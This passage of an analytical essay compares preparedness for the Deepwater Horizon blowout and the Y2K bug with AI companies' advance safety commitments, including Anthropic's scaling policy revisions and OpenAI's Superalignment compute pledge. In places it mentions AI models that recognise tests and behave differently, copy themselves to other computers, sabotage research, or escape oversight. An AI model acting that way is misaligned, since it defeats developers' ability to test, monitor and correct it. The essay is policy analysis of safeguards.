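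BP's own interests should have favoured preparation. *But, who cares, it’s done, end of story*, a chapter of the National Oil Spill Commission's final report, puts the company's eventual payments at tens of billions of dollars. This weakens the argument that a company will prevent a disaster because it would be hurt too.

### Would a remote trigger have helped?

An acoustic trigger closes a blowout preventer by sending sound through the water, so it can work after a rig has lost power. According to the environmental group Bellona, Norway and Brazil required such triggers, but the United States didn't. A study for the American regulator had advised against them in 2003 because they were "very costly". They cost about $500,000 each, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarised in rockdem's *Department of Interior Agency Said No to Backup Safety Valve, in 2003* (2010). That was less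 than a thousandth of the cost of replacing the rig.

The explosion cut the rig's power and left survivors unable to operate the pipe-cutting ram, as gCaptain's *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* recounts. This is the best argument for a trigger, but a trigger couldn't have saved the 11 who died, because the gas had already passed the blowout preventer when the crew first tried to close it.

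The trigger might not have stopped the oil either. On April 22 robots tried three ways of setting off the same ram, and it still didn't seal the well. A signal on the first night would have reached the ram before sand had worn it down. But investigators later found that the drill pipe had buckled to one side, where the blades couldn't cut it cleanly. If the pipe had already buckled by that night, a quicker signal would have made no difference. The price was still a poor reason to reject the triggers, since another blowout might have left the ram in working order.

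### How well the emergency effort worked

The emergency did attract money and talent. BP's teams could buy almost anything they needed, and one contractor recalled that BP would buy a machine shop if it couldn't get its work done first. Exxon, Shell and other rivals sent help. Steven Chu, the energy secretary and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, recruited outside scientists. BP spent more than $1.6 billion on controlling the well. Within three months, its engineers had built and used a device that the industry had never kept ready for deep water.

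By then, though, most of the harm had happened. About 80% of the oil that left the reservoir ended up in the sea. The government also didn't supervise BP effectively until late May. At first its offshore regulator had at most five people in Houston trying to follow BP's work, and one of them missed more than half of the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend.

BP was also lucky that the well stayed in one place and that the failed attempts didn't make the leak much worse, so engineers could keep trying. The Commission's staff pointed out that many smaller companies couldn't have paid for such an effort. An AI company might not get a second attempt if a model had copied itself to other computers.

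### Ready-made caps and new rules

On July 21, 2010, six days after the well closed, Exxon Mobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips announced a non-profit joint venture, the Marine Well Containment Company, and committed $1 billion to it. Its first system, which included a capping stack, was ready in February 2011. The Joint Industry Task Force's *Final Report on Industry Recommendations to Improve Subsea Well Control and Containment* (2012) explains that the industry put such interim equipment in place while it worked on longer-term systems.

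The companies had a commercial reason to hurry. The government had halted deepwater drilling after the spill, and in November 2010 the regulator told companies that wanted to drill to show that they could get containment equipment. It approved the first deepwater well under the new requirements at the end of February 2011.

BP submitted its spill response plan in June 2009, almost ten months before the blowout. If the regulator had demanded a capping stack then, the industry could probably have had one ready in time, since the lead time was about seven months.

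Oil Spill Commission Action's *Assessing Progress* (April 2012), a follow-up by members of the original commission, found the country much better prepared, though the new equipment was still unproven in a deepwater blowout. The government tightened its rules on blowout preventers in 2016, relaxed some of them in 2019 and strengthened some again in 2023. Before the 2019 changes, *When All Hell Breaks Loose*, by the watchdog group POGO, warned that companies were drilling deeper, hotter wells as memories of the disaster faded. The Trump administration has since moved to reunite the offshore regulators that the government separated after the spill.

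## The year 2000 computer problem

Unlike BP, which couldn't know when one of its wells would blow out, the owners of old computer systems in the 1990s knew the exact date by which they had to repair them, and most met the deadline. Fixing the year 2000 problem, or "Y2K", is the best example of a very large protective job that people finished on time, though there is still disagreement about how much of the work was necessary.

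### What was wrong

Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so 1995 became 95 and 2000 became 00. To find the age of a child born in 1995, such a program would calculate

00 − 95 = −95

instead of 2000 − 1995 = 5. Payroll software at Berlin's German Opera took a child like this to be 95 years old and denied the parents a family subsidy, according to Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years, which works out at $2.50 a day. Comparisons between dates went wrong too. A bank card issued in 97 and valid until 00 seemed to have expired before the bank issued it.

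To store all four digits of the year, programmers had to change the program, its data and every other system that exchanged dates with it. A cheaper repair left the data unchanged and made the program infer the century, for example by reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This only postponed the problem, in this example until 2020. Many owners bought new systems instead.

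### Why nobody fixed it earlier

Leaving out the "19" made sense in the 1960s, when a punched card held 80 characters and computer memory was very expensive. Alan Greenspan, who headed the US Federal Reserve, told Congress he had been proud of saving space this way when he wrote programs in the 1960s and 1970s. It hadn't occurred to him that the programs would last more than a few years.

In *Distributing liability*, Mulvin (2020) traces the first warning to the programmer Bob Bemer, who in 1971 advised "extreme caution" with two-digit years. In 1979 Bemer wrote that programs might fail in 2000. Managers had little reason to pay for a fix, since the benefit would probably go to their successors. According to a Columbia Engineering oral history, one manager told a worried employee that the problem was 22 years away and somebody would fix it by then.

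*Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, explains that programmers expected the fault to disappear as owners replaced their computers. Sandia's managers had used the same argument against refitting old bombs. But new systems often had the same fault. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) describes a British bank that was installing new accounting software in 1986. Its computer security manager pointed out that the software used two-digit years and would fail from 1999, starting with 180-day deposits. Senior managers replied that the board had already approved the plan. The security manager resigned, and the bank later spent a fortune on repairs that it could have avoided by choosing different software.

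### Who forced the work

By the mid-1990s most IT managers understood the danger, but few senior managers did. In a British survey of May 1995, 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15% of senior managers. Only 8% of organisations had done a full audit.

Auditors got the attention of company boards. By 1997, Thomas writes, most audit firms had told their clients to get proof that their critical systems would keep working. Without it, the auditors might not be able to approve the accounts on the assumption that the company would stay in business. Visa prepared monthly fines for banks whose terminals rejected cards expiring in 2000. An insurance association proposed a clause excluding damage from any computer's failure to recognise a date, which would have left owners with more of the losses. The Society of Actuaries' *The Untold Story of Risk and Insurance* recounts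 that insurers also expected disputes over whether existing policies would pay for the repairs.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told public companies that the rules against fraud applied to what they disclosed about their readiness. This worked slowly. The Senate committee called disclosure a "blunt" tool and found that companies revealed disappointingly little in March 1998. Some left the subject out because they didn't think it threatened their business.

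The federal government was slow to prepare its own computers. In May 1997, only 21% of the critical systems in the 24 largest departments and agencies were ready. The following March, GAO, Congress's auditing office, warned in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) that some systems would miss the deadline at the current pace. President Clinton had just set up a council to coordinate the work, and a House subcommittee was publicly grading each agency. By December 1999, 99.9% of the critical systems were ready, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). That took two and a half years of hard work after at least a year of slow progress.

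### What it cost

Nobody kept a full account of what the year 2000 problem cost. In the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), estimates for the United States range from about $100 billion, from the Commerce Department, to as much as $225 billion, from the consultants Gartner. Thomas roughly estimates the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion, and The Guardian Weekly puts it at more than $560 billion. The federal government's own bill rose from an early estimate of $2.3 billion, reported by GAO, to about $8.3 billion.

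These totals overstate the safety cost, because companies would have bought some of the new equipment anyway. Many companies also finished the work with their first complete list of the computer systems they owned.

In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead it fell to a few cents because software tools became very good at finding and fixing dates, so owners who waited paid less. This supports Ord's and Hanson's point that people who work on a problem later have better tools, but these tools existed only because other owners had started early and paid for them.

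### The American laws on disclosure and liability

Companies needed to know whether their suppliers' products would work, but a supplier could be sued if its answer turned out to be wrong. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited the liability of companies that shared such information in good faith. That summer, the Justice Department had also said that sharing information about the problem with competitors would not in itself raise an antitrust issue. Felstead suggests similar guidance for AI companies.

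The first lawsuit over the fault came in July 1997 from Produce Palace, a Michigan supermarket whose cash registers crashed when they read cards expiring after 1999. The case settled for $250,000. Gartner predicted that damages across the country could reach $1 trillion, more than it estimated the repairs would cost.

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce asked Congress for protection from lawsuits. Trial lawyers and consumer groups objected that companies would have less reason to fix their products if customers couldn't sue. Clinton threatened a veto but signed the Y2K Act on July 20, 1999. The act gave companies 90 days to correct a fault before a lawsuit could go ahead, and generally made each defendant pay only for its own share of the harm. For small companies, it limited punitive damages to $250,000 or three times the compensation, whichever was less. According to FindLaw,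 one of its stated aims was to encourage repairs before failures occurred. But the act can't have had much to do with starting repairs, because it came less than six months before 2000 and the fear of lawsuits had already prompted companies to begin them.

### What failed in January 2000

Hundreds of systems malfunctioned, and their owners fixed most of them quickly. The Pentagon lost the use of a satellite intelligence system for a few hours and didn't fully restore it until January 3. Thomas attributes the failure to a faulty repair. Wind-shear alarms failed at several American airports for up to about two hours, but the weather was good enough that it didn't matter. By mid-February, Medicare contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099.

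Reports of more serious failures need to be read with some care. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries. *Y2K Aftermath* has a long list of incidents, which the committee couldn't verify, but for nuclear plants it mostly mentions minor faults in systems that didn't affect safety. At the same time, many failures never became public. Thirty-two countries officially reported none, although reliable news services had found some there. The Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

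The worst known harm came from a computer system used by British hospitals, which got pregnant women's dates of birth wrong and so miscalculated their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw an unusual number of babies with the condition. The system had given 154 women wrong results, and Mulvin reports that at least two had terminations because of the error.

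### Did they need to do it?

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin says he thinks most of the money was wasted. He points out that Italy's official year 2000 body first met in February 1999 and that many small firms and schools did almost nothing, yet they had few serious problems. He would have repaired only the most critical systems in advance and fixed the others if they failed.

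Quiggin made this case in 1999, so he wasn't relying on hindsight. Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, reached a similar view three weeks before the deadline. He had results from a survey of the university's more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which ran everything from kitchens to particle accelerators. None of the faults found would have seriously disrupted the university if ignored until January. He also knew of British companies spending hundreds of millions of pounds while Korean and Czech companies with similar equipment did nothing.

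Defenders of the repairs reply that Italy had fewer computers and less interconnected systems. Quiggin calls this absurd for a rich country, and adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble. Spending figures don't resolve this disagreement. Italy did some work, spending about $97 per telephone line in 1999 compared with about $195 in the United States, but the Americans had already spent most of their money by then.

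A better reply is that the late starters relied on other people's work. Suppliers sent corrected software to customers everywhere, and multinational companies repaired their foreign offices and pushed local utilities to get ready. Some owners set their clocks back or had extra staff ready to do the work by hand. Quiggin asks why Australia couldn't have done the same. Perhaps it could have, but somebody had to pay for the first repairs.

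Tests made before the deadline are better evidence than the quiet New Year. When a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers to January 1, 2000, they shut down the reactor. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. BP's exploration business told its consultants that one error found on its oil platforms justified the whole programme. Thomas, who reports these cases, led Deloitte's international year 2000 consulting and had an interest in the work, but the nuclear plant's owner could see the reactor shut down without relying on a consultant.

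Most equipment passed such tests. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers. About 10% used dates at all, and 4% of those, or roughly three, had a fault. Kraft therefore had to make

832/3 ≈ 277

checks for each fault it found. Ignoring the cost of the repair itself, that was worthwhile only if one failure would have cost more than 277 checks. For a production line that might have to throw away its food, it probably was.

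The same calculation shows why so many people overspent. In late 1998 experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, or one fault for every 33 to 50 checks, so checking nearly everything was reasonable. A year later, tests put the rate at 0.001%, or one fault for every 100,000 checks, which made checking nearly everything mostly a waste.

Quiggin argues that people should have noticed sooner. Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come in 1999, and no critical system failed that year, so he expected none in 2000 either. The inference is a little too strong. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and Gartner's ratio would imply between five and six in 2000 (3 × 65/35). Even so, that would have been far from the collapse some people feared.

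Twenty-five years later Quiggin, in *Y2K*, still complained that nobody had seriously evaluated the spending, but he accepted that the work on critical systems had mattered. Repairing large payment, payroll and control systems was probably worthwhile, but much of the checking of other equipment probably was not. The hospital error shows the risk of relying too much on later repairs, which work only if somebody notices the failure before it does lasting harm.

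Quiggin's explanation for the waste matters more for a forecast about developers. A manager who skipped the repairs would get little credit for the savings and all the blame for a failure, while one who overspent could always say the repairs had worked. In the United States, a company that had ignored the problem was also likely to lose in court. These incentives were strong enough to produce too much protection.

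### What AI developers have and lack

Four conditions made early action likely, and AI developers have at best two of them in part:

| Condition | Year 2000 repairs | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Known to everyone | Nobody knows when crunch time will start |
| A fault the owner can test for | Set the clock forward | Possible for today's models, not for future ones |
| Harm falls on the owner | Mostly | For ordinary faults, but much less for disasters |
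| Rivals gain little by skipping the work | Mostly true | A rival may take the lead |

The fixed date probably mattered most. John Koskinen, who ran Clinton's council, called it an "immutable deadline" in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020). Most owners still began only about four years before the deadline, a quarter of a century after Bemer's first warning. The late start worked because they could plan backwards from a known date, but an AI company that waits until the danger feels close has no such date.

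Testing was also unusually easy. In 1997 Chrysler turned an assembly plant's clocks to December 31, 1999, and found that the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. An AI company can test its monitors by attacking them, but it can't test them on next year's model by setting a clock forward. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, a problem that didn't arise with year 2000 software.

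A company that skipped the repairs saved some money but gained no permanent lead over its rivals, and it risked losing customers who wanted proof that its systems would work. Companies also depended on one another, so banks checked on telephone companies, which checked on power companies. By contrast, an AI developer that skips a safeguard saves time as well as money, and the extra time helps it in a race.

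The White House budget office told GAO that the year 2000 problem was much simpler than computer security, because it was finite, had a fixed deadline and needed no long-term research. AI safeguards are more like security in all three respects. Governments could still create some of the pressure that a fixed deadline brings. A law could set a date by which companies must show that their agent monitoring covers all internal use, and auditors could refuse to sign the accounts of a company that can't show it. But lawmakers would have to guess at the date, and crunch time might come before it.

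## Safety promises AI companies made in advance

An AI company can promise to have safeguards in place when a model reaches a certain capability, so it doesn't have to guess a date. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023. Two months earlier, OpenAI had pledged a share of its computing power to one safety team. Both companies were preparing for models much more dangerous than the ones they had, so their promises are direct evidence of whether AI developers will invest in safety early.

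### What the third safety level required

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

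The policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's standards for biological laboratories. According to a Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Amodei, an ASL-2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but nothing more useful than a search engine would find, while an ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. Once a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic had to make it harder to steal and harder to trick into giving dangerous information. Until those safeguards were ready, the company would have to weaken the model, block some of its answers or not release it.

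These safeguards are a hard test of whether a developer will accept a worse product for the sake of safety, because they mostly protect people who aren't its customers, while the filters can slow the model down or block customers' harmless requests.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy, which includes its October 2024 plans for ASL-3. The misuse filters would have four layers:

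- Access controls would let trusted customers, such as safety testers, use the model with adjusted filters.
- Classifiers would check requests and answers in real time, updating their score as the model wrote.
- Slower monitors would look again afterwards, with a cheap model passing anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- Staff would look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the filters, and quickly patch them.

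Anthropic planned to protect the weights by requiring more than one person to approve access and by planting fake weights as bait for intruders. It said many of the security measures were already in place, but its teams were still building the filters.

In the same update, Anthropic admitted to some lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model could do. In one area, it hadn't designed the tests to leave the promised margin between a model's ability and the danger level. Anthropic judged that none of this had put safety at much risk. It then relaxed two of the requirements it had missed, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin. Its reasons were sensible: frequent deadlines had taken time away from better testing, and nobody knew how to calculate the margin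 precisely.

### The concern about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei that people might be able to use the model to help make biological weapons. Anthropic was also closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Anthropic's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California, so they worked from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. They offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours. Amodei replied that they wouldn't do a good job that way and told them to take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it after a short delay that Amodei called "painful".

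The policy seems to have affected what Anthropic did under commercial pressure, but this was a mild test because the delay was short and the result was the one the company would have wanted. If the result had gone the other way, Anthropic would have had a few days' warning and, judging by when it finished the safeguards, about three months of work on them still to do. It would have had to choose between holding the model back and weakening it.

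### Activation with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it hadn't established that it was. The release came 20 months after the first policy and seven months after the company published its plans. The lead time was probably between seven and 20 months, since Anthropic had begun some of the work before October 2024.

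These misuse filters are the best evidence so far that an AI company will build safeguards before a disaster, even when no law requires them. However, such filters are among the easier safeguards to build quickly, because a company can test them on existing models and update them after release.

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard already excluded attacks by employees working for a highly capable foreign state, and version 2.2 of the policy also excluded other sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without filters, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights.

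That is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but the timing makes it look as if the company changed the requirement to one it could meet. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the requirement as first written.

In version 2.1, in March 2025, Anthropic had also dropped an earlier promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It did so because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups and it thought it more practical to review the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. One critic feared that a company could gradually escape its own rules through small edits. The later versions give a good deal of support to that concern.

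### The rewrite of February 2026

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic was acting early again, though writing a report takes much less work than building a safeguard.

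Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy, version 3.0. The older versions had promised safeguards regardless of what other companies did. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic expects to do by itself from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

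Anthropic explained this by the race between developers. It argued that if one company paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. In Gan's race model, the chance of catastrophe still fell when one of three labs decided on its own to slow down, because its rivals then slowed down too. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if falling behind would do more harm than its pause would prevent.

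Anthropic replaced the old promises with a pledge to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. It calls these goals targets, "not hard commitments", and says it will grade itself against them in public. It also says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it.

Researchers at GovAI thought that, on balance, it was better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave promises in place that it wouldn't follow. They valued the new reports, though these still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

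This honesty helps forecasters, since a promise that a company will drop under pressure is worse than none if governments rely on it. But the rewrite also shows that Anthropic kept its original promise while the safeguards were manageable, and withdrew it when the next ones looked as if they might make the company lose its position.

### What changed in each version

| Version | Tightened | Loosened or left open |
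|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tests every six months, with no fixed margin |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to states' weapons programmes | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | Sophisticated insiders left out of ASL-3 security |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports and public goals | No unilateral promise to meet the recommended safeguards |
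| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold | Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet it |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's trustees can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | | New wording for the threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Full reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regularly cleared staff |

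Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026. The trustees in the table belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board. Their new power is one of the few changes that let someone outside management insist on something.

Anthropic has redefined the threshold for automated AI research more than any other, and says it has proven difficult to put into practice. The current version compares rates of progress. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and better methods are worth another factor of three. Together they improve AI by a factor of

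3 × 3 = 9.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years of progress into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still grows only threefold, the remaining factor of 27 has to come from better methods.

The July version adds that the threshold isn't met if AI is doing a great deal of the research but overall progress is steady or slowing. Anthropic's reason is that whatever is limiting progress may continue to limit it, which would prevent runaway acceleration. This exclusion makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it is a weakness in a trigger for safeguards, because an AI that does most of the research has many chances to sabotage that research, whatever the overall pace.

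### What happens at the AI research threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic declared this threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Under the older approach, it would have had to show at that point that stronger safeguards were in place. Under the current policy, Anthropic commits to much less than it recommends for the industry.

Under the recommendation, a developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to steal its weights. That would probably take roughly "SL4" security, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The developer should also have controls that no insider, including its chief executive, can bypass. For itself, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security but does not commit to reaching SL4 by any date. It also promises to log all critical AI development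 work and have AI search the logs for trouble, a goal it calls "eyes on everything".

Anthropic has met some of these goals. By April 2026 it had launched the security projects. It also aimed to find more jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it did this with an automated system in October, almost three months early. Anthropic had stated only moderate confidence that it would meet this goal, which suggests it did not pick an easy one, as companies that set their own goals can.

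Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a model that crosses the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, it will match those safeguards before continuing. Neither promise covers a close race against at least one careless rival, which is when outsiders most need a company to hold back. Both promises also depend on knowing what rivals are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not commit to doing so.

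Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. The November announcement named no such model, so it is also unclear whether this duty has begun.

In October Anthropic said it would publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework is due about two months after Anthropic came to expect the pace to double.

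### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there, led it. OpenAI said such AI could threaten humanity's existence and that nobody yet knew how to control it. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

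*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got close to that, citing about six people familiar with its work. OpenAI reassigned computing power every quarter, and the team's share of the regular budget was far smaller. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. It did publish research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

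Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could mean 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. These readings are very different. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and its supply then doubled every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. Then the share of the total going to safety would be

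- 20 units a year: 80/1,500 ≈ 5.3%
- 5 units a year: 20/1,500 ≈ 1.3%

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the resources it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of all its resources, so even on a generous reading the pledge comes to about a twentieth of the total.

Later reporting by *The New Yorker*, which Tech Brew summarised in April 2026, put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. The team lasted less than a year, which weakens the possible defence that this was the slow start of a plan to deliver most of the computing power in 2027. Sutskever left and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team. Goldman (2024) relayed a report that the team's work would become part of the company's broader research.

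Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work for much later models. That view of which research is useful is defensible, but it means doing the work closer to the time, and it doesn't explain why the company had promised something else.

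Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence when Altman returned. One source said the shortage had existed from the start. In either case, the team needed a powerful ally to win arguments over chips, much as Tokyo Electric's engineers needed Muto. Publicly promising a specific number did not remove that need, because nobody outside the company could check the number or do anything about a shortfall.

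### What companies promise in numbers now

By late 2026 no leading AI company appeared to have a public promise in force to spend a fixed share of its computing power on safety. The figures they do publish describe what they have spent:

- Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development driven by AI used about 12%.
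- OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

These two figures aren't comparable. Anthropic's covers one week and a category the company defined itself, and Anthropic expected its numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down. OpenAI's is the computing needed to run one safeguard. If monitoring added 20% to all of a company's research computing, it would make up 20/120, or about 17%, of the new total, even with no new safety research. A promise stated as a percentage therefore needs to define safety work, which OpenAI's pledge didn't do.

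Some outsiders want companies to try again. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026) proposed that companies commit to spending 25% of their computing power on safety by the time AI reaches 205 on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. By the post's figures, GPT-6 Astra scores 169. One forecasting model puts AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210, so the commitment would fall due shortly before then. The writer took the 25% figure from the nuclear industry, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital cost, and admitted that it was obviously not enough. The analogy is loose, but the design improves on OpenAI's because outsiders could at least see when the promise fell due.

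### The plan to have AI do the safety work

The leading companies' most important promise about crunch time, and their vaguest, is to use AI labour for safety work. In outline, a company first builds AI about as good at research as its own staff. It uses monitoring and other controls so that people can use the AI's work without fully trusting it. The AI then helps to make a somewhat more capable successor safe, the successor does the same for the next model, and so on.

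People have to keep judging AI's work as it becomes harder for them to follow. Google DeepMind's answer, "amplified oversight", and Anthropic's, "scalable oversight", both involve using AI to help people check other AI. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that checking everything slows the work down, but that people who stop checking may hand the AI the power to take over.

One of the earlier accounts of what had to be ready for this came from Sam Bowman, who manages safety research at Anthropic. His 2024 essay, known as "the Checklist", gave his own view of what the company would have to get right. He assumed that AI able to replace people in any job they can do remotely, AI research included, would probably arrive within the decade. Before then, he wanted Anthropic to have:

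- training methods that largely solved the problem of aligning the first such models
- outside safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a model were trying to cause it
- security against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states
- clear demonstrations of new risks, to convince people outside the company

He expected much of the remaining work to happen afterwards, with AI's help. He thought that if Anthropic had adequate safeguards for AI well beyond human ability, it would probably be because AI had greatly sped up safety research in between. By the end of that middle period, the company would need a complete solution to the core problems of alignment.

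The most detailed reply to the Checklist concentrated on security. The critic thought that once AI made researchers more than five times as productive at improving AI, governments would make stealing it a top priority, so the developer would need RAND's highest level of protection, SL5. Bowman's standard was closer to SL4. He described this standard as roughly the most Anthropic could manage without heavily interfering with its research, even though he expected the weights to become one of the most sought-after resources in history. The critic was right to see a mismatch, because a thief's motive depends on what the weights are worth, not on how much inconvenience the company can tolerate.

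Anthropic may already have reached the critic's threshold of a fivefold gain in research labour. In 2026 its staff informally estimated the gain at about twelvefold, and even half that would exceed the threshold. The company's actual security may be better than it has promised, but two years after the Checklist, its policy treats even SL4 as a recommendation to the industry.

The same critic predicted that Anthropic would be unlikely to pause when it was obviously unnecessary, because it could easily amend its policy, and that commitments beyond ASL-3 would probably concern procedures more than specific safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, with its reports, reviews and public goals, largely fits this forecast.

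### Whether companies will shift their AI to safety

Michael Dickens argues that the plan may fail because companies won't carry it out. AI companies already employ many human researchers, and most of them work on making AI more capable. Dickens asks why it would make sense to put most human-level AIs on safety but not most of the human researchers now. He expects companies to assign the AIs as they assign their staff, with a small minority on safety.

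AI companies might say that today's AI is far from dangerous and that they will change course when it gets close to being so. Dickens sees little reason to expect this of real companies, though he accepts that an ideal one could do it. The leading company will still have a rival a few months behind, and can give the same reason for hurrying as before. He thinks a company that means to put safety first later should prove it by doing so now.

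The outcome of OpenAI's pledge supports Dickens's view. The company had called the problem critical, quantified its commitment and appointed a founder to lead the effort, yet managers gave the chips to other work when that work competed for them. Crunch time would intensify this competition because each chip would be worth more to capability research.

A commenter on Dickens's post questions whether companies need to shift resources at all. If a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment and keeps spending 5% once it has human-level AI, alignment might still keep pace because, as Shah argued, the same AI would speed up both alignment and capabilities work.

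The reply is correct that a constant share keeps the ratio between the two kinds of research constant. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly safety becomes harder. Take Anthropic's 6%, which leaves 94% for everything else, and suppose for the sake of argument that this is exactly enough today. If the safety work needed for each step in capability doubles with every new generation of models, then after three generations it is eight times as large, and the ratio has to rise from 6/94 to 48/94. Safety would then need

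48/(48 + 94) ≈ 34%

of the total.

There is a consideration on the other side, which the reply also raises. A shortage of computing power may slow capability research more than alignment research. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally for capability, as in Cotra's formula, while safety research depends mostly on labour, with exponents of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for computing power. If AI multiplies labour by ten and computing power stays the same, then

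- capability research speeds up by 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times
- safety research speeds up by 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3 times.

Safety research gains a factor of two even if its share stays the same, which offsets one of the three doublings. The exponents are invented, and safety research may gain less if people have to check most of the results. The reply argued only that a constant share doesn't doom the plan, not that 5% would be enough. It also suggested that the chance of success keeps rising with the resources a company commits.

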